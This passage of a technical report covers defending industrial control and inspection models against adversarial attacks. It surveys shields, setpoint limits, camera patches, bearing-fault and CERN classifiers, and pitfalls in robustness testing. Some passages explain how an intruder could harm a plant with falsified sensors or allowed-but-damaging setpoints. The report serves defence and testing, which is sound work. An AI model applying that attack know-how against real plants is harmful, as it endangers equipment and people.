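A shield checks a controller's behaviour and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. It can be a set of fixed rules or another trained model. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, built a shield from two trained parts. A detector predicts whether the current state is likely to lead to a safety violation. If so, a backup policy trained for safety takes over until the detector classifies the state as safe again. Neither part requires access to the original controller's internals, so a plant could in principle add such a shield to a controller supplied by another company.

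The experiments tested 20 controllers for simulated robots, an F-16 aircraft, a helicopter, a pendulum and groups of cars. The attack searched for small changes in state that would lead the controller to cause a violation. It succeeded in 0.3% to 15% of attempts, and random changes nearly always succeeded less often. With the shield in place, 83% to 100% of the attacks found against the original controllers no longer caused a violation, and average performance fell by 5.78%.

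Xiong and colleagues also attacked the shielded controllers afresh, which is the more demanding test:

| Simulated system | Original attacks stopped | Reduction in unsafe states found by a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 91.9% | 22.9% |
| One-legged robot (one of three controllers) | 97.8% | 28.0% |
| Four-legged robot (one of five controllers) | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| F-16 aircraft | 96.4% | 96.7% |
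| Group of eight cars | 100% | 100% |

For the humanoid, the shield stopped nine out of ten known attacks, but a new search found more than three quarters as many unsafe states as before. The detector had learned from earlier attacks and could miss different ones. A robot also can't be rescued from some states, for example when it is already falling. Xiong and colleagues therefore don't claim that the shield guarantees safety.

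Their attack changed the actual state of the system, as a gust of wind or a bump in the ground would, but the shield still received correct information about that state. The experiments do not cover an intruder who falsifies a sensor that the controller and the shield share. A shield in a plant therefore needs some sensors of its own, as a safety instrumented system does.

Approaches such as shields suit process plants better than robots. According to the 2024 survey, these approaches suit well-controlled environments, where the uncertainties are known and engineers can specify the constraints. A plant's engineers usually know the permitted temperatures and pressures, and a conventional controller can serve as the backup.

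### Fixed limits on setpoints

The simplest shield limits the setpoint and how fast it can change. Suppose a learned controller sets the temperature of a reactor, and the PLC accepts only setpoints between 60 and 90 °C that move by at most 0.5 °C a minute. Every minute, the PLC calculates

new setpoint = old setpoint + the requested change, limited to ±0.5 °C,

and then cuts off anything below 60 or above 90 °C. If the setpoint is 75 °C and the model suddenly requests 200 °C, the setpoint is 75.5 °C after one minute and 80 °C after ten. It reaches 90 °C after 30 minutes and stays there, whatever the model requests. An alarm on requests outside the permitted range would sound in the first minute and give operators nearly half an hour to switch to manual control.

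These limits hold for any model and any attack on it, because they do not depend on how the model reached its decision. But the PLC has to enforce them, because if they run on the same computer as the model, an intruder who controls that computer can change both.

Limits on how fast the temperature can change also delay necessary changes. Under such a limit, a reactor that has to cool quickly still takes an hour to go from 90 to 60 °C. Engineers can allow faster changes in the safe direction, but not every process has a safe direction. Cooling may be safe for the reactor and still let the product solidify in the pipes.

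A falsified thermometer reading bypasses the setpoint limits. If the thermometer reads 20 °C too low and the setpoint is 90 °C, the controller heats the reactor to 110 °C, even though the setpoint stays within its range and the model may be working correctly. The rate limit does not help, because it applies to the setpoint and not to the real temperature, which can rise as fast as the heater allows. Stopping this attack requires a second thermometer on separate wiring, ideally connected to an independent safety system that cuts the heating at, say, 95 °C.

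Limits on single setpoints also don't prevent unsafe combinations. A reactor may be safe at 88 °C with plenty of cooling water and at 65 °C with a low flow, but it could overheat at 88 °C with a low flow. To prevent this, the PLC needs a rule that covers both setpoints, such as a minimum flow that rises with the temperature.

An attacker can do harm using only allowed setpoints and combinations. Holding a batch at 85 °C when the recipe calls for 70 °C could ruin it. Moving the setpoint between 60 and 90 °C and back takes two hours, so the equipment would go through 12 cycles a day, and repeated heating and cooling can crack welds and seals. Narrower limits for each recipe would prevent the spoiled batch, and a cap on how far the setpoint can move in total each day would reduce the wear. Both leave the learned controller less freedom to improve the process, which is usually the reason for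 installing it.

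## Inspection cameras and machine sensors

A learned controller typically reads a few dozen values at a time. An inspection camera image at the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 colour values, and a vibration sensor can send thousands of readings a second. An attacker therefore has many more inputs to alter, and no simple rule like a tank's water balance relates one pixel to the next.

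### Pixels in a file and objects in front of the camera

An attacker can change the image after the camera has taken it, or change the scene in front of the camera. Changing the image requires access to the camera's software, its network link or the computer that runs the model, but lets the attacker set every pixel exactly. Changing the scene requires only a visible object. *SpaNN* (2025), which presents a detector for attacks that change the scene, lists stickers, printed patterns and projected images. The attacker can't control exact pixel values this way. According to *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (2022), the lens, the image sensor and changes in distance, angle and lighting all affect how the object appears in the image the model receives.

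Tests on image files show how a model responds to an attacker who already controls its data. Researchers can repeat them on thousands of images, but the results don't show that anyone could produce the same images with a real object. A test with a printed patch shows whether that patch worked under the conditions tried. If it failed, a better patch might still succeed.

### Image files from a Philips factory

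*Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) describes an inspection station at the Philips factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands. A printer applies a logo to a product and triggers a camera, which takes a picture. A lamp and a reflection box keep the light constant. A convolutional network on an industrial server classifies the print as good, double or interrupted, and the product then goes to assembly or to waste.

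*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) reports attacks on a similar model that inspects the upper part of babies' soothers. The classifier was 93% to 98% accurate on untampered pictures. Single-step, repeated-step and DeepFool attacks each reduced its accuracy below 30%, while a fourth attack, NewtonFool, reduced it only to 84%.

The researchers then tried four ways of cleaning the pictures. Coarser colour values, JPEG compression and smoothing each restored accuracy to 98% against DeepFool, but rebuilding the picture with less variation between pixels did not. All four failed against the single-step and repeated-step attacks. Slight blurring can undo DeepFool's small changes, much as rounding undid the Carlini-Wagner attack on the simulated chemical plant. The researchers had also designed the altered pictures to fool the unprotected model, whereas an attacker who knew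 about the smoothing could allow for it.

Adversarial training was the most robust defence in these tests. The trade article *Defending Against Adversarial AI Attacks on Machine Vision Systems* (Amos, 2025) recommends randomly compressing, cropping or slightly blurring each picture before it reaches the model. Random changes are harder for an attacker to plan for than fixed ones, but the soother results suggest that a plant should not rely on them alone.

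An intruder who controls the camera's data link may not need adversarial inputs, since sending a stored picture of a good product would also get a defective one through. Adversarial inputs are useful when the picture has to show the actual product, for example because it includes a serial number or someone reviews the archive later. An intruder on the industrial server could probably change the verdict directly. Robust training doesn't prevent either of these simpler attacks, so the plant also has to secure the link and the server.

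Anastasiou's team added a second network that sorts pictures into six groups, with separate groups for original and attacked pictures of each of the three print classes. Such a network learns from known attacks, and the classifiers that Jia and colleagues trained on altered water-treatment data sometimes failed when the changes were larger or smaller than those in training. The logo data are also unbalanced. Of 3,564 pictures, 2,700 show good prints, so a model that passed every product would be 76% accurate.

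### Steel surfaces and doubtful cases

Poor picture quality can cause an inspection model to make errors even without an attacker. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) trained a network to distinguish six kinds of defect on steel surfaces. It correctly classified 99.26% of about 270 test pictures. When the researchers artificially degraded the pictures, accuracy fell to 87.78% at the mildest level and below 40% at stronger ones.

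The system sends a picture to a person if the network's confidence is below 0.90 or if its two most likely answers are less than 0.10 apart. The second condition is redundant, because an answer with a probability of at least 0.90 is always at least 0.80 ahead of the next. Only 33 test pictures passed the check, and the network had classified all of them correctly. People would have had to inspect the other 88%, including the two pictures the network had misclassified.

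Sending low-confidence pictures to inspectors is a sensible precaution against dirt or a failing lamp, but nobody tested the system against an attack. An attacker with access to the network's gradients can keep altering a picture until the network is more than 90% confident in the wrong answer. The system automatically accepts steel with scratches and rejects steel with rolled-in scale, so the attacker would try to make the network classify scale as a scratch. Inspectors might notice the attack if they also checked a random sample of high-confidence pictures.

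### Printed patches

A patch covers only part of the picture but can change that part completely. To make it work from different angles, the attacker optimises it over many simulated views:

maximise over δ the average over t of L(A(x, δ, t), y).

Here δ is the patch, t is a combination of position, rotation and similar changes, and A pastes the patch into the picture x accordingly. L is the model's loss for the correct answer y.

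Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, compared the effects of the same adversarial patch in digital and printed form. They pointed a webcam at a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person. The patch targeted a version of YOLO, a widely used network that finds and names objects, and was usually a quarter as wide as the image. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones.

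| Condition | Printed patch | Patch pasted into the file |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted by up to 40° about two of the axes | Worked | Worked, more strongly |
| Turned by more than 20° about the remaining axis | Failed | Failed |
| Dimmer scene | Worked | Worked |
| Overexposed scene | Failed | Worked |
| One example of coloured light | Detector scored 0.40 | Detector scored 0.14 |

The researchers had trained a small network to reproduce the coloured light's effect in digital images as closely as possible, but the digital test still overstated the attack. The detector's score was about 64% lower in the digital test than in the physical test indoors. Amos writes that environmental factors cut the success of patches by up to 64% in field tests. That figure probably comes from this indoor comparison, which measures the gap between digital and physical tests.

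The patches also had less effect at greater distances. In the file, the patch had no effect on the tennis racket when they were more than about 400 pixels apart. In tests on 540 phone-camera frames in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased from 0 to 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the attack.

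Two defences, LGS and NAPGuard, effectively removed the printed patch. Another, PAD, had done well on digital images but fell behind many others in the physical test because it mistook people for patches. Inspection could have a similar problem, since a defence that erases unusual regions might also erase a crack or a stain. *SpaNN* presents a patch detector with a reported accuracy of at least 96.64% for image classification. If errors were equally likely on attacked and untouched pictures, 96.64% accuracy would mean about 336 false alarms a day on a line that photographs 10,000 products daily.

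These experiments did not use factory cameras. A station like the one at Philips keeps the light constant and the product in nearly the same place, which removes much of the variation that made the patches fail. An attacker who knew the station could design a patch for that single view, but would have to put it on every product or inside the station, where staff might see it. Regularly sending a part with a known defect past the camera could reveal a patch inside the station. Amos also suggests comparing the camera's result with other data, such as torque or barcode readings, which a patch does not affect.

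### Six models of bearing faults

Rotating machines often fail because of worn bearings, and models can recognise the wear from vibration. Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, attacked six networks trained on recordings from Case Western Reserve University. Each example has 2,048 readings taken at 12,000 a second, or about 0.17 seconds of vibration, and belongs to normal operation or one of nine faults. All six networks were more than 99% accurate on clean data.

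The attacker knew each network completely and tried either to cause any wrong diagnosis or to cause a particular one. The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Network | Any wrong diagnosis, single step | Any wrong diagnosis, repeated steps | Chosen diagnosis, single step | Chosen diagnosis, repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDCNN (convolutional, wide first filters) | 97.5 | 99.9 | 15.85 | 29.55 |
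| LeNet (convolutional) | 79.95 | 99.95 | 0.05 | 9.95 |
| Residual network | 92.25 | 95.2 | 20.3 | 31.25 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 65.8 | 96.4 | 12.75 | 96.5 |
| One-dimensional convolutional network | 85.55 | 94.25 | 19.45 | 0 |
| BiLSTM (recurrent) | 81.45 | 92.15 | 1.35 | 5.45 |

The changes that Chen and Yan describe as small do not appear small by their own measure, the logarithm of the ratio of the signal's energy to the change's energy. For repeated steps aimed at any wrong diagnosis, this was between 0.61 and 0.88, so the signal had only four to eight times as much energy as the change. Since energy grows with the square of amplitude, the change was typically between a third and a half as large as the signal. The single-step changes were much smaller, at 11% to 17% of the signal, so the two methods were not allowed equally large changes.

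Repeated steps could easily steer only AlexNet to a chosen diagnosis, and Chen and Yan noticed that only AlexNet lacked a normalisation layer, which subtracts the average of a batch of data and divides by its standard deviation. Attacks became less successful when the layer was added to AlexNet and more successful when it was removed from the other networks. However, the five networks that already had the layer gave a wrong diagnosis in at least 92% of the repeated-step attacks. The 0% result for the one-dimensional network is also suspicious, because a single step succeeded in 19.45% of cases. Repeated steps with a larger change should do at least as well, so the attack probably got stuck.

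Most of the wrong diagnoses were of other faults. Chen and Yan found it harder to make a faulty bearing look normal, which an attacker would need to do to make the machine break down. A technician sent to repair the wrong part of a bearing would probably still find the damage.

They list physical force on the sensor as a possible attack but altered only recordings. To reproduce the change at the machine, an attacker would have to shake the sensor in a precise pattern, synchronized with vibration that nobody can predict exactly. An attacker who alters the data between the sensor and the model avoids this problem.

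Newer work has tested bearing models on the same recordings under heavier noise. *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026), for example, evaluates a network at seven noise levels. These tests are relevant to loud factories but provide little evidence about robustness to attacks.

### Detecting an attack before choosing a model

Maintenance models often predict how long a machine will last. As with fault diagnosis, adversarial training can reduce their accuracy on clean data. *DODEM* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2023) tries to avoid this trade-off by keeping two versions of the model. A detector checks each window of sensor data for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the adversarially trained version makes the prediction. Otherwise, the standard version does.

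The detector learns only from untampered data. It condenses each window into 37 features, such as the average, the range and measures of how irregular the signal is, and uses the local outlier factor to judge whether those features are unusual. For the adversarially trained version, Gungor and colleagues made altered examples with a network trained on a different set of engines. These were often more harmful than examples from a network trained on the same set. In one case they raised the average prediction error to 79.9 operating cycles, compared with 46.7. An attacker without the plant's own data may therefore still find a useful substitute.

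The tests used four sets of data from simulated aircraft engines, three gradient-based attacks with ε = 0.1, and seven prediction models. Between 1% and 20% of the windows were adversarial inputs. Averaged over these shares, DODEM's error was 21% to 49% lower than with standard training, depending on the engines and the attack, and 15% to 37% lower than with adversarial training alone.

The detector averaged 89% on F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. This weighting suits the detector because a missed attack can add more error than a false alarm. Suppose the standard model is wrong by 15 cycles on untampered data and 60 under attack, while the other version of the model is wrong by 25 on untampered data and 30 under attack. A false alarm then adds 10 cycles to the error, and a missed attack adds 30.

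On one set of engines, the detector's F2 score rose from 78% when 1% of windows were adversarial to 98% when 20% were. Gungor and colleagues conclude that rare attacks are harder to recognise, but a change in precision alone could explain the difference. A detector that caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.4% of untampered windows would score 78% in the first case and 99% in the second.

Two features of the test favour the defence. The researchers reported the detector settings that scored best on data containing attacks, and a plant would not have such data in advance. Their attacks also targeted only the prediction models. An attacker who knew about DODEM would look for changes that the detector misses, and the prediction would then come from the standard version, the more vulnerable of the two.

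### A classifier that aligns crystals at CERN

The most careful of these studies concerns a particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which uses bent crystals to steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. This works only within a very narrow range of angles, which operators find by rotating the crystal and watching two radiation monitors. When the crystal is aligned, the losses recorded beside it usually fall, and those recorded at the absorber rise sharply. A convolutional network takes windows of up to 630 time steps from both monitors as input and classifies the crystal as aligned, not aligned, or in a misleading position where it traps particles less well.

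Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, searched for small disturbances that change this classification. They were mainly concerned with electronic noise and beam fluctuations, not intruders, but looked for the worst case as an attacker would. A fluctuation in the beam affects both monitors, so they described the change to monitor c at time t as

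σ_c × (0.10 × uₜ + 0.02 × vₜ,c),

where σ_c is the standard deviation of that monitor's readings in the window, and u and v lie between −1 and 1. The value of u is the same for both monitors, while v can differ.

If the standard deviations are 50 and 10 units, the shared part can raise the two readings together by 5 and 1 units, while the separate parts can change them by only 1 and 0.2. Each reading can therefore move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the gap between the monitors, also measured in standard deviations, can change by only 0.04. It could change by 0.24 if the readings moved independently by the same amounts. The smaller limit on the gap matters because alignment typically moves the monitors in opposite directions, which shared noise cannot do.

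### What happens when a test leaves out preprocessing

Before a window of readings reaches the network, software subtracts each monitor's average, divides by its standard deviation and pads short windows with zeros. If every reading rises by 5 units, subtracting the average removes the change. An attack on the processed numbers can still raise all of them, although no real signal could do that. It can also alter the zeros, which don't come from the monitors.

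Fink and colleagues therefore made these steps part of the model, so the attack had to work through them. They then left out parts of the description and checked whether the resulting attacks still worked on the complete software. Robust accuracy here is the share of 296 test windows whose classification the attack failed to change. Foolbox and ART are software packages for such attacks.

| What the attack takes into account | Package | Robust accuracy reported | After the check |
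|---|---|---|---|
| Shared noise and all preprocessing | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Shared noise and all preprocessing | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| As above, but average and standard deviation stay fixed | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| As above, but the attack may alter the added zeros | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Independent noise with preprocessing | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| Independent noise without preprocessing | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

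In the last row, the network appears to have almost no robustness, but most of those attacks fail on the complete software. Tests can also overestimate robustness. An attack that is allowed to alter the zeros is weaker because the software removes those changes, and after the check the network appears 8 points more robust than it is. Even with a correct description, Foolbox altered the verdict on about 13 more windows than ART did, so one package's result is at best an upper limit on robustness.

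### Fine-tuning and the attacks that remained

Fink and colleagues next continued training the finished network on adversarial inputs, which they call adversarial fine-tuning.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Robust accuracy, half the budget | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| Robust accuracy, full budget | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| Robust accuracy, twice the budget | 39.2% | 57.8% |

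Fine-tuning led the network to classify just one more clean window correctly, which is evidence only that it did no harm. On the simulated chemical plant, broad adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by 13 points, but that training used changes of up to 0.30 standard deviations, and the network had to distinguish 29 conditions, compared with three at CERN. The CERN network was also trained on only 1,689 labelled examples, and Fink and colleagues suggest that the altered examples served as useful extra data.

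Attacks still succeeded on 14% of windows at the full budget and 42% at twice the budget. Fine-tuning makes the network more resistant to the changes that the training attack finds, but doesn't guarantee that every window is a safe distance from a class boundary. Some windows probably lie so close to a boundary that a small change moves them across it. The true robustness could be even lower, because a gradient attack can miss changes that would succeed. A proof would establish the true robustness, but common verification tools have difficulty with the division by each window's standard deviation.

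Fink and colleagues also altered part of a complete scan, giving each reading a single false value that stayed the same in every window containing it. This is more realistic than altering each window separately. In the targeted stretch, the network consistently output the misleading position while the crystal was aligned, which would lead operators to repeat the scan. The test was a single example on one recorded scan, and the attack could use later readings to choose how to alter earlier ones.

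### From the accelerator to a production line

The percentages apply to CERN's crystals and monitors, but the method can also be used in industrial plants. Two vibration sensors on the same motor also respond to shared disturbances, and many plant models rescale each window of data before classifying it. Engineers can measure how much of their sensors' noise is shared, set a separate perturbation budget for each sensor, and run the attack through the plant's own preprocessing.

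The correlated budget suits disturbances that affect all sensors together. An intruder who has taken over one sensor can break the correlation, so testing for intrusion also requires independent changes to each sensor. In the CERN study, allowing independent changes lowered robust accuracy from 79.4% to 66.9%.

The bearing and crystal experiments altered recorded signals, and DODEM used simulated ones. They show that the models can fail when someone changes their data, and how much certain defences help against such changes, but not that anyone could cause the same errors by shaking a machine or disturbing a beam. For bearings, researchers could test this by attaching a controllable shaker to a test rig, playing back the calculated changes and recording the sensor readings and the model's output.

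## How to test robustness before deployment

Operators who want to rely on a model have to test it with their own plant's sensors, software and safety limits, because published experiments describe other people's models, data and attackers.

### The order of a test

Engineers first use the plant's wiring and network diagrams to list the signals that an intruder could change. For each signal, they record whether a false value would reach the controller, the model or both, because hiding an attack on the water-treatment data was much easier when only the detector received false readings. A sensor on separate wiring can be left off the list if someone has traced the cable to confirm that the wiring is separate.

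Engineers then need to set a perturbation budget for each listed signal, in engineering units. An intruder who has replaced a level gauge can report anything from 0 to 1,000 mm, while interference on its cable might add 3 mm. Engineers should write down the pass marks at the same time, because a team that chooses them after seeing the results can pass any model. A draft international standard on testing neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires organisations to set and justify thresholds before the assessment.

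A test attack has to run through the whole data pipeline, including rescaling, gap filling and the alarm logic. At CERN, leaving out the preprocessing made a network look almost defenceless, even though most of the attacks would have failed on the complete software.

Testers should also give the attacker full knowledge of the defence. If the system adds random noise, for example, an adaptive attack averages its gradients over many noisy copies. If a second model screens the data, the attack searches for readings that get past both models. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) recommends a white-box attack for testers who have the model and a substitute model for those who have only its data. A random forest has no gradient, so testing one requires a black-box attack even when testers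 have the model. They can query a copy of it as often as they need without setting off a real alarm.

Next, testers measure the attack's effect on the process because, as Urbina and colleagues point out, an attacker can adjust the damage continuously. For a tank, testers should report the highest actual level reached before an alarm, in millimetres.

Finally, engineers repeat the test whenever the model changes. For a network that keeps learning, the ISO/IEC draft requires an assessment on both the new and old data. The draft also covers moving a network to other hardware, which can change its arithmetic. For instance, if a small PLC stores each reading in 8 bits, a gauge that covers 1,000 mm has steps of about 4 mm.

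### Is the altered sample still dangerous?

An attack can fool a detector by undoing the harm it was supposed to hide. Perales Gómez and colleagues give the example of an intruder who closes valves to cut off a district's water. If the attack alters the valve positions until the detector accepts them, it may have opened the valves again. An ordinary test would count this as a successful attack.

The researchers used additional classifiers, called support models, to filter out harmless altered samples. They first trained a recurrent and a convolutional network on Tennessee Eastman data to classify five successive sets of 52 readings. They call these networks anomaly detectors, although both were trained on labelled faults and so work like fault-diagnosis models. The attack shifted every value of an abnormal sample by 0.005 standard deviations at each step and stopped when the network classified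 the sample as normal, or after 100 steps. Two support models based on decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost, then classified the altered sample. If both classified it as normal, the researchers discarded it as harmless.

For the n samples that remain, empirical robustness is

ER = (1/n) × Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖,

where xᵢ is the original sample, x′ᵢ the altered one, and the double bars stand for length. A higher value means that the attack had to change the samples more. The formula gives an average, but the published headline figures are medians:

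| | Recurrent network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on clean data | 0.929 | 0.976 |
| Abnormal samples attacked | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Samples the network then called normal | 2,652,192 | 3,007,479 |
| Samples kept after the support models' check | 2,382,082 | 2,545,456 |
| Median empirical robustness | 0.601 | 1.110 |

Perales Gómez and colleagues describe these results as changes of 60% and 111% of the original sample. The percentages make the changes sound larger than they are because the data was first rescaled so that each sensor's average became zero. For example, if a pressure averages 2,700 kPa with a standard deviation of 50 kPa, a reading of 2,720 kPa becomes 0.4. Changing that value by 111% shifts it by 0.44, or 22 kPa, which is less than 1% of the pressure. The attack could not move any value by more than half a standard deviation in 100 steps.

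The measure also excludes samples on which the attack failed. These were about 1.35 million samples (34%) for the recurrent network, which the measure ranks as weaker, and 0.99 million (25%) for the convolutional network. The recurrent network is the more robust of the two when ranked by the attack's success rate, so a plant should report both the measure and the success rate.

The support models are also a weak point. Their F1 scores were 0.844 and 0.781, well below those of the networks they check. A change that fools the network may also fool them, in which case the method discards a dangerous sample. Perales Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that other support models could give different results. The choice matters because both networks appeared about twice as robust without the filter. The support models also judge only whether a sample resembles the training data. Testers have to run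 the attack in a simulator to find out whether the reactor would still overheat.

The ISO/IEC draft advises using an estimate of the smallest change that alters a network's decision only to compare models, never as an absolute assessment. The same caution makes sense for empirical robustness, a related measure.

### Errors that flatter or distort a result

Some attacks fail only because the model hides its gradients, as the distilled networks on the simulated chemical plant did. Testers can check for this by running the attack with no limit on how much it may change the input. An attacker who can change everything can replace a faulty window with a normal one, so accuracy on faulty windows should fall to almost zero. If it does not, the attack is broken, and its results under tighter limits are not evidence that the model is robust.

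A robustness test can also go wrong by counting altered samples that no plant could produce. A gradient step can set an on/off valve to 0.4, or make the level jump by 300 mm in a tank that fills at 2 mm a minute. Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *VAASI*, a method for making altered samples that are valid but still abnormal. In their 2024 summary of that work, they call existing attacks infeasible in industry because those attacks mainly handle continuous values and neglect categories such as valve states. Deleting the impossible samples afterwards is not enough, because a real attacker would search among the possible ones from the start.

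Random splits cause leakage between the training and test sets with any data recorded over time. Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes, the historian stores one record a second, and engineers put a random 80% of the records in the training set. Each test record from the attack then has a 96% chance of having a training record one second before or after it, so the model can score well by memorising the attack. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* cites earlier studies that warn of this leakage. Leaving out one data point at a time, which the ISO/IEC draft lists among its validation methods, would cause the same problem with plant data.

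Each attack should therefore be entirely in one set, with a gap around it. After-effects also need attention, because the SWaT labels count the time the plant takes to settle after an attack as normal operation, which raises thresholds. Zizzo and colleagues counted data as clean only from 600 seconds after one attack until 100 seconds before the next.

### One alarm, full marks

Many studies of anomaly detectors use point adjustment, a scoring rule that credits a detector with a whole attack period if it raises an alarm at any moment within it. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to make an operator look. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which the rule increases a detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing its alarms.

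The rule rewards guessing. Take a recording of 10,000 time steps with ten attacks of 100 steps each, and a "detector" that raises an alarm at random on 2% of all steps. It hits about 20 of the 1,000 attack steps and raises 180 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.03. But the chance of at least one alarm during a given attack is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With point adjustment, the detector gets credit for about 867 attack steps. Its precision rises to 83% and its F1 to 0.85.

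*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that, under point adjustment, random anomaly scores could match the best published methods and an untrained model did comparably well. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced the effect on synthetic data, where random scores reached an F1 of 0.891. He then tested the metrics that have replaced point adjustment on six public benchmarks, which did not include SWaT or WADI. A single run of random guessing could not easily get a high score on any of them, but keeping the best of several runs could on affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly. The best of three runs reached 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the 250 series in the main benchmark, and the best of 41 did so on 98% of them. Metrics based on precision and recall were mostly resistant to this. A plant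 comparing suppliers should therefore ask how many training runs were done to get each reported figure.

Guessing can also raise another of the newer scores, known as VUS, according to *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), which corrects for it by subtracting what a random detector would get:

adjusted score = (score − random score) / (best possible score − random score).

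If a detector scores 0.90 where guessing scores 0.85, the adjusted score is only 0.33.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite F-score when one warning per attack is enough. This score calculates recall over attacks and precision over individual time steps. The random detector above scores 0.18 on it. The same paper describes a variant of point adjustment that accepts only alarms within the first k steps of an attack. This suits plants because engineers can derive k from the time it takes for something to overflow or overheat.

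Generous time limits have a similar effect. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) counts an alert up to 15 minutes after a SWaT attack as a detection, since the effects of an attack can persist. The shortest attack lasts two minutes, and a detector that gave one random false alarm an hour would have about a one in four chance of being credited with detecting it.

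### Thresholds chosen with the answers in hand

Suppose three recorded attacks cause residuals of 8, 12 and 30 mm, and normal operation seldom exceeds 5 mm. An engineer who knows this sets the threshold at 7 mm and reports that the detector caught all three. An engineer who has seen only normal data might choose 10 mm and miss the first attack. The second result is the better guide to how the detector will handle an attack nobody has recorded. Lyu calls it standard practice to report the F1 at whichever threshold turns out best, so many published scores rely on thresholds chosen with knowledge of the attacks.

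*PhaseNet++* (2026), a detector tested on SWaT, avoids both this error and point adjustment. It sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on separate validation data, without using attack labels. This is sound for research, but a plant would need a stricter threshold. If 1% of normal windows raise an alarm and the detector decides once a minute, operators get about 14 false alarms a day.

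### Four kinds of trial

Attack tests are one of several ways to examine a model, and each can reject some models that another would pass.

| Trial | Grounds for rejecting the model | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Attack testing | One feasible attack that causes harm | The attacks tried did not work within the stated budget |
| Formal verification | A counterexample within the budget | No change within the budget alters the output |
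| Digital-twin trial | The simulated process leaves its safe limits | The process tolerates the tested attacks, if the simulation is accurate |
| Running without authority | Too many false alarms or unusable advice | The model worked on this plant during these weeks |

Formal verification can also be inconclusive, which engineers should not treat as a pass. A complete proof has the same limits as the certificates described earlier.

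A digital twin, here any simulation matched to a particular plant, lets testers run an attack all the way to an overflow. Testers can also use it to generate many attacks. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) modified a chemical-plant simulator to generate more than 200. Engineers should first replay real disturbances in the twin and compare the results with the plant's records. If the simulated pressure is sometimes wrong by 30 kPa, a simulated attack that stops 20 kPa short of the safety limit doesn't show that the plant is safe. The twin should also include bad weather and other changes in the surroundings. *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods* (Sobonski and Roedig, 2024) tested detectors on a simulated autoclave. Simple detectors did very well, but fluctuating environmental conditions were a significant challenge.

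Running a model without authority means feeding it live data while sending its output only to a log or an engineer. This is the best test of false alarms, but a short trial can't rule out occasional ones. A detector that averages one false alarm every ten days still has a 5% chance of raising none in 30 days. The trial should also cover unusual conditions. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that disturbed radio links varied enough to set off false alarms in detectors that monitor the timing of network messages.

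Real attacks will probably not occur during the trial, so testers can learn about missed attacks only by falsifying a copy of the live data, as Erba and colleagues did at WADI. The log can show that a learned controller would have requested a dangerous setpoint, but not whether it would have kept the process stable, because the old controller is still running the plant.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

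The main international standards on assessing robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, written by a joint committee of ISO and IEC. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives an overview of methods. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full standard on formal verification. Part 3, a draft dated December 2025, covers statistical methods, including attack testing. The British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (BSI, 2026), appeared as a draft in February 2026, and the Finnish consultation on the ISO/IEC text closed on 6 April.

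The Part 3 draft covers test procedure well but attackers much less thoroughly. Testers must examine each kind of disturbance separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. They must also check the model regularly in operation, more often where the risk is higher. The clause on measuring adversarial robustness is only two sentences long. It defines robustness as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum change to the input and lists a few methods, including single and repeated gradient steps. A plant that followed the clause literally could pass a model that resists these methods only because its gradients are hidden. The draft also leaves the pass mark to the organisation and applies only to neural networks, although many detectors in plants are simpler models.

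### A worked acceptance test

The following test uses the water tank from the beginning of this report, and its results are invented. The detector predicts each level from the last reported level and the flow meters on the inlet and drain. It ignores the first 0.5 mm of the residual each minute and sounds an alarm when the running total of the excess reaches 15 mm.

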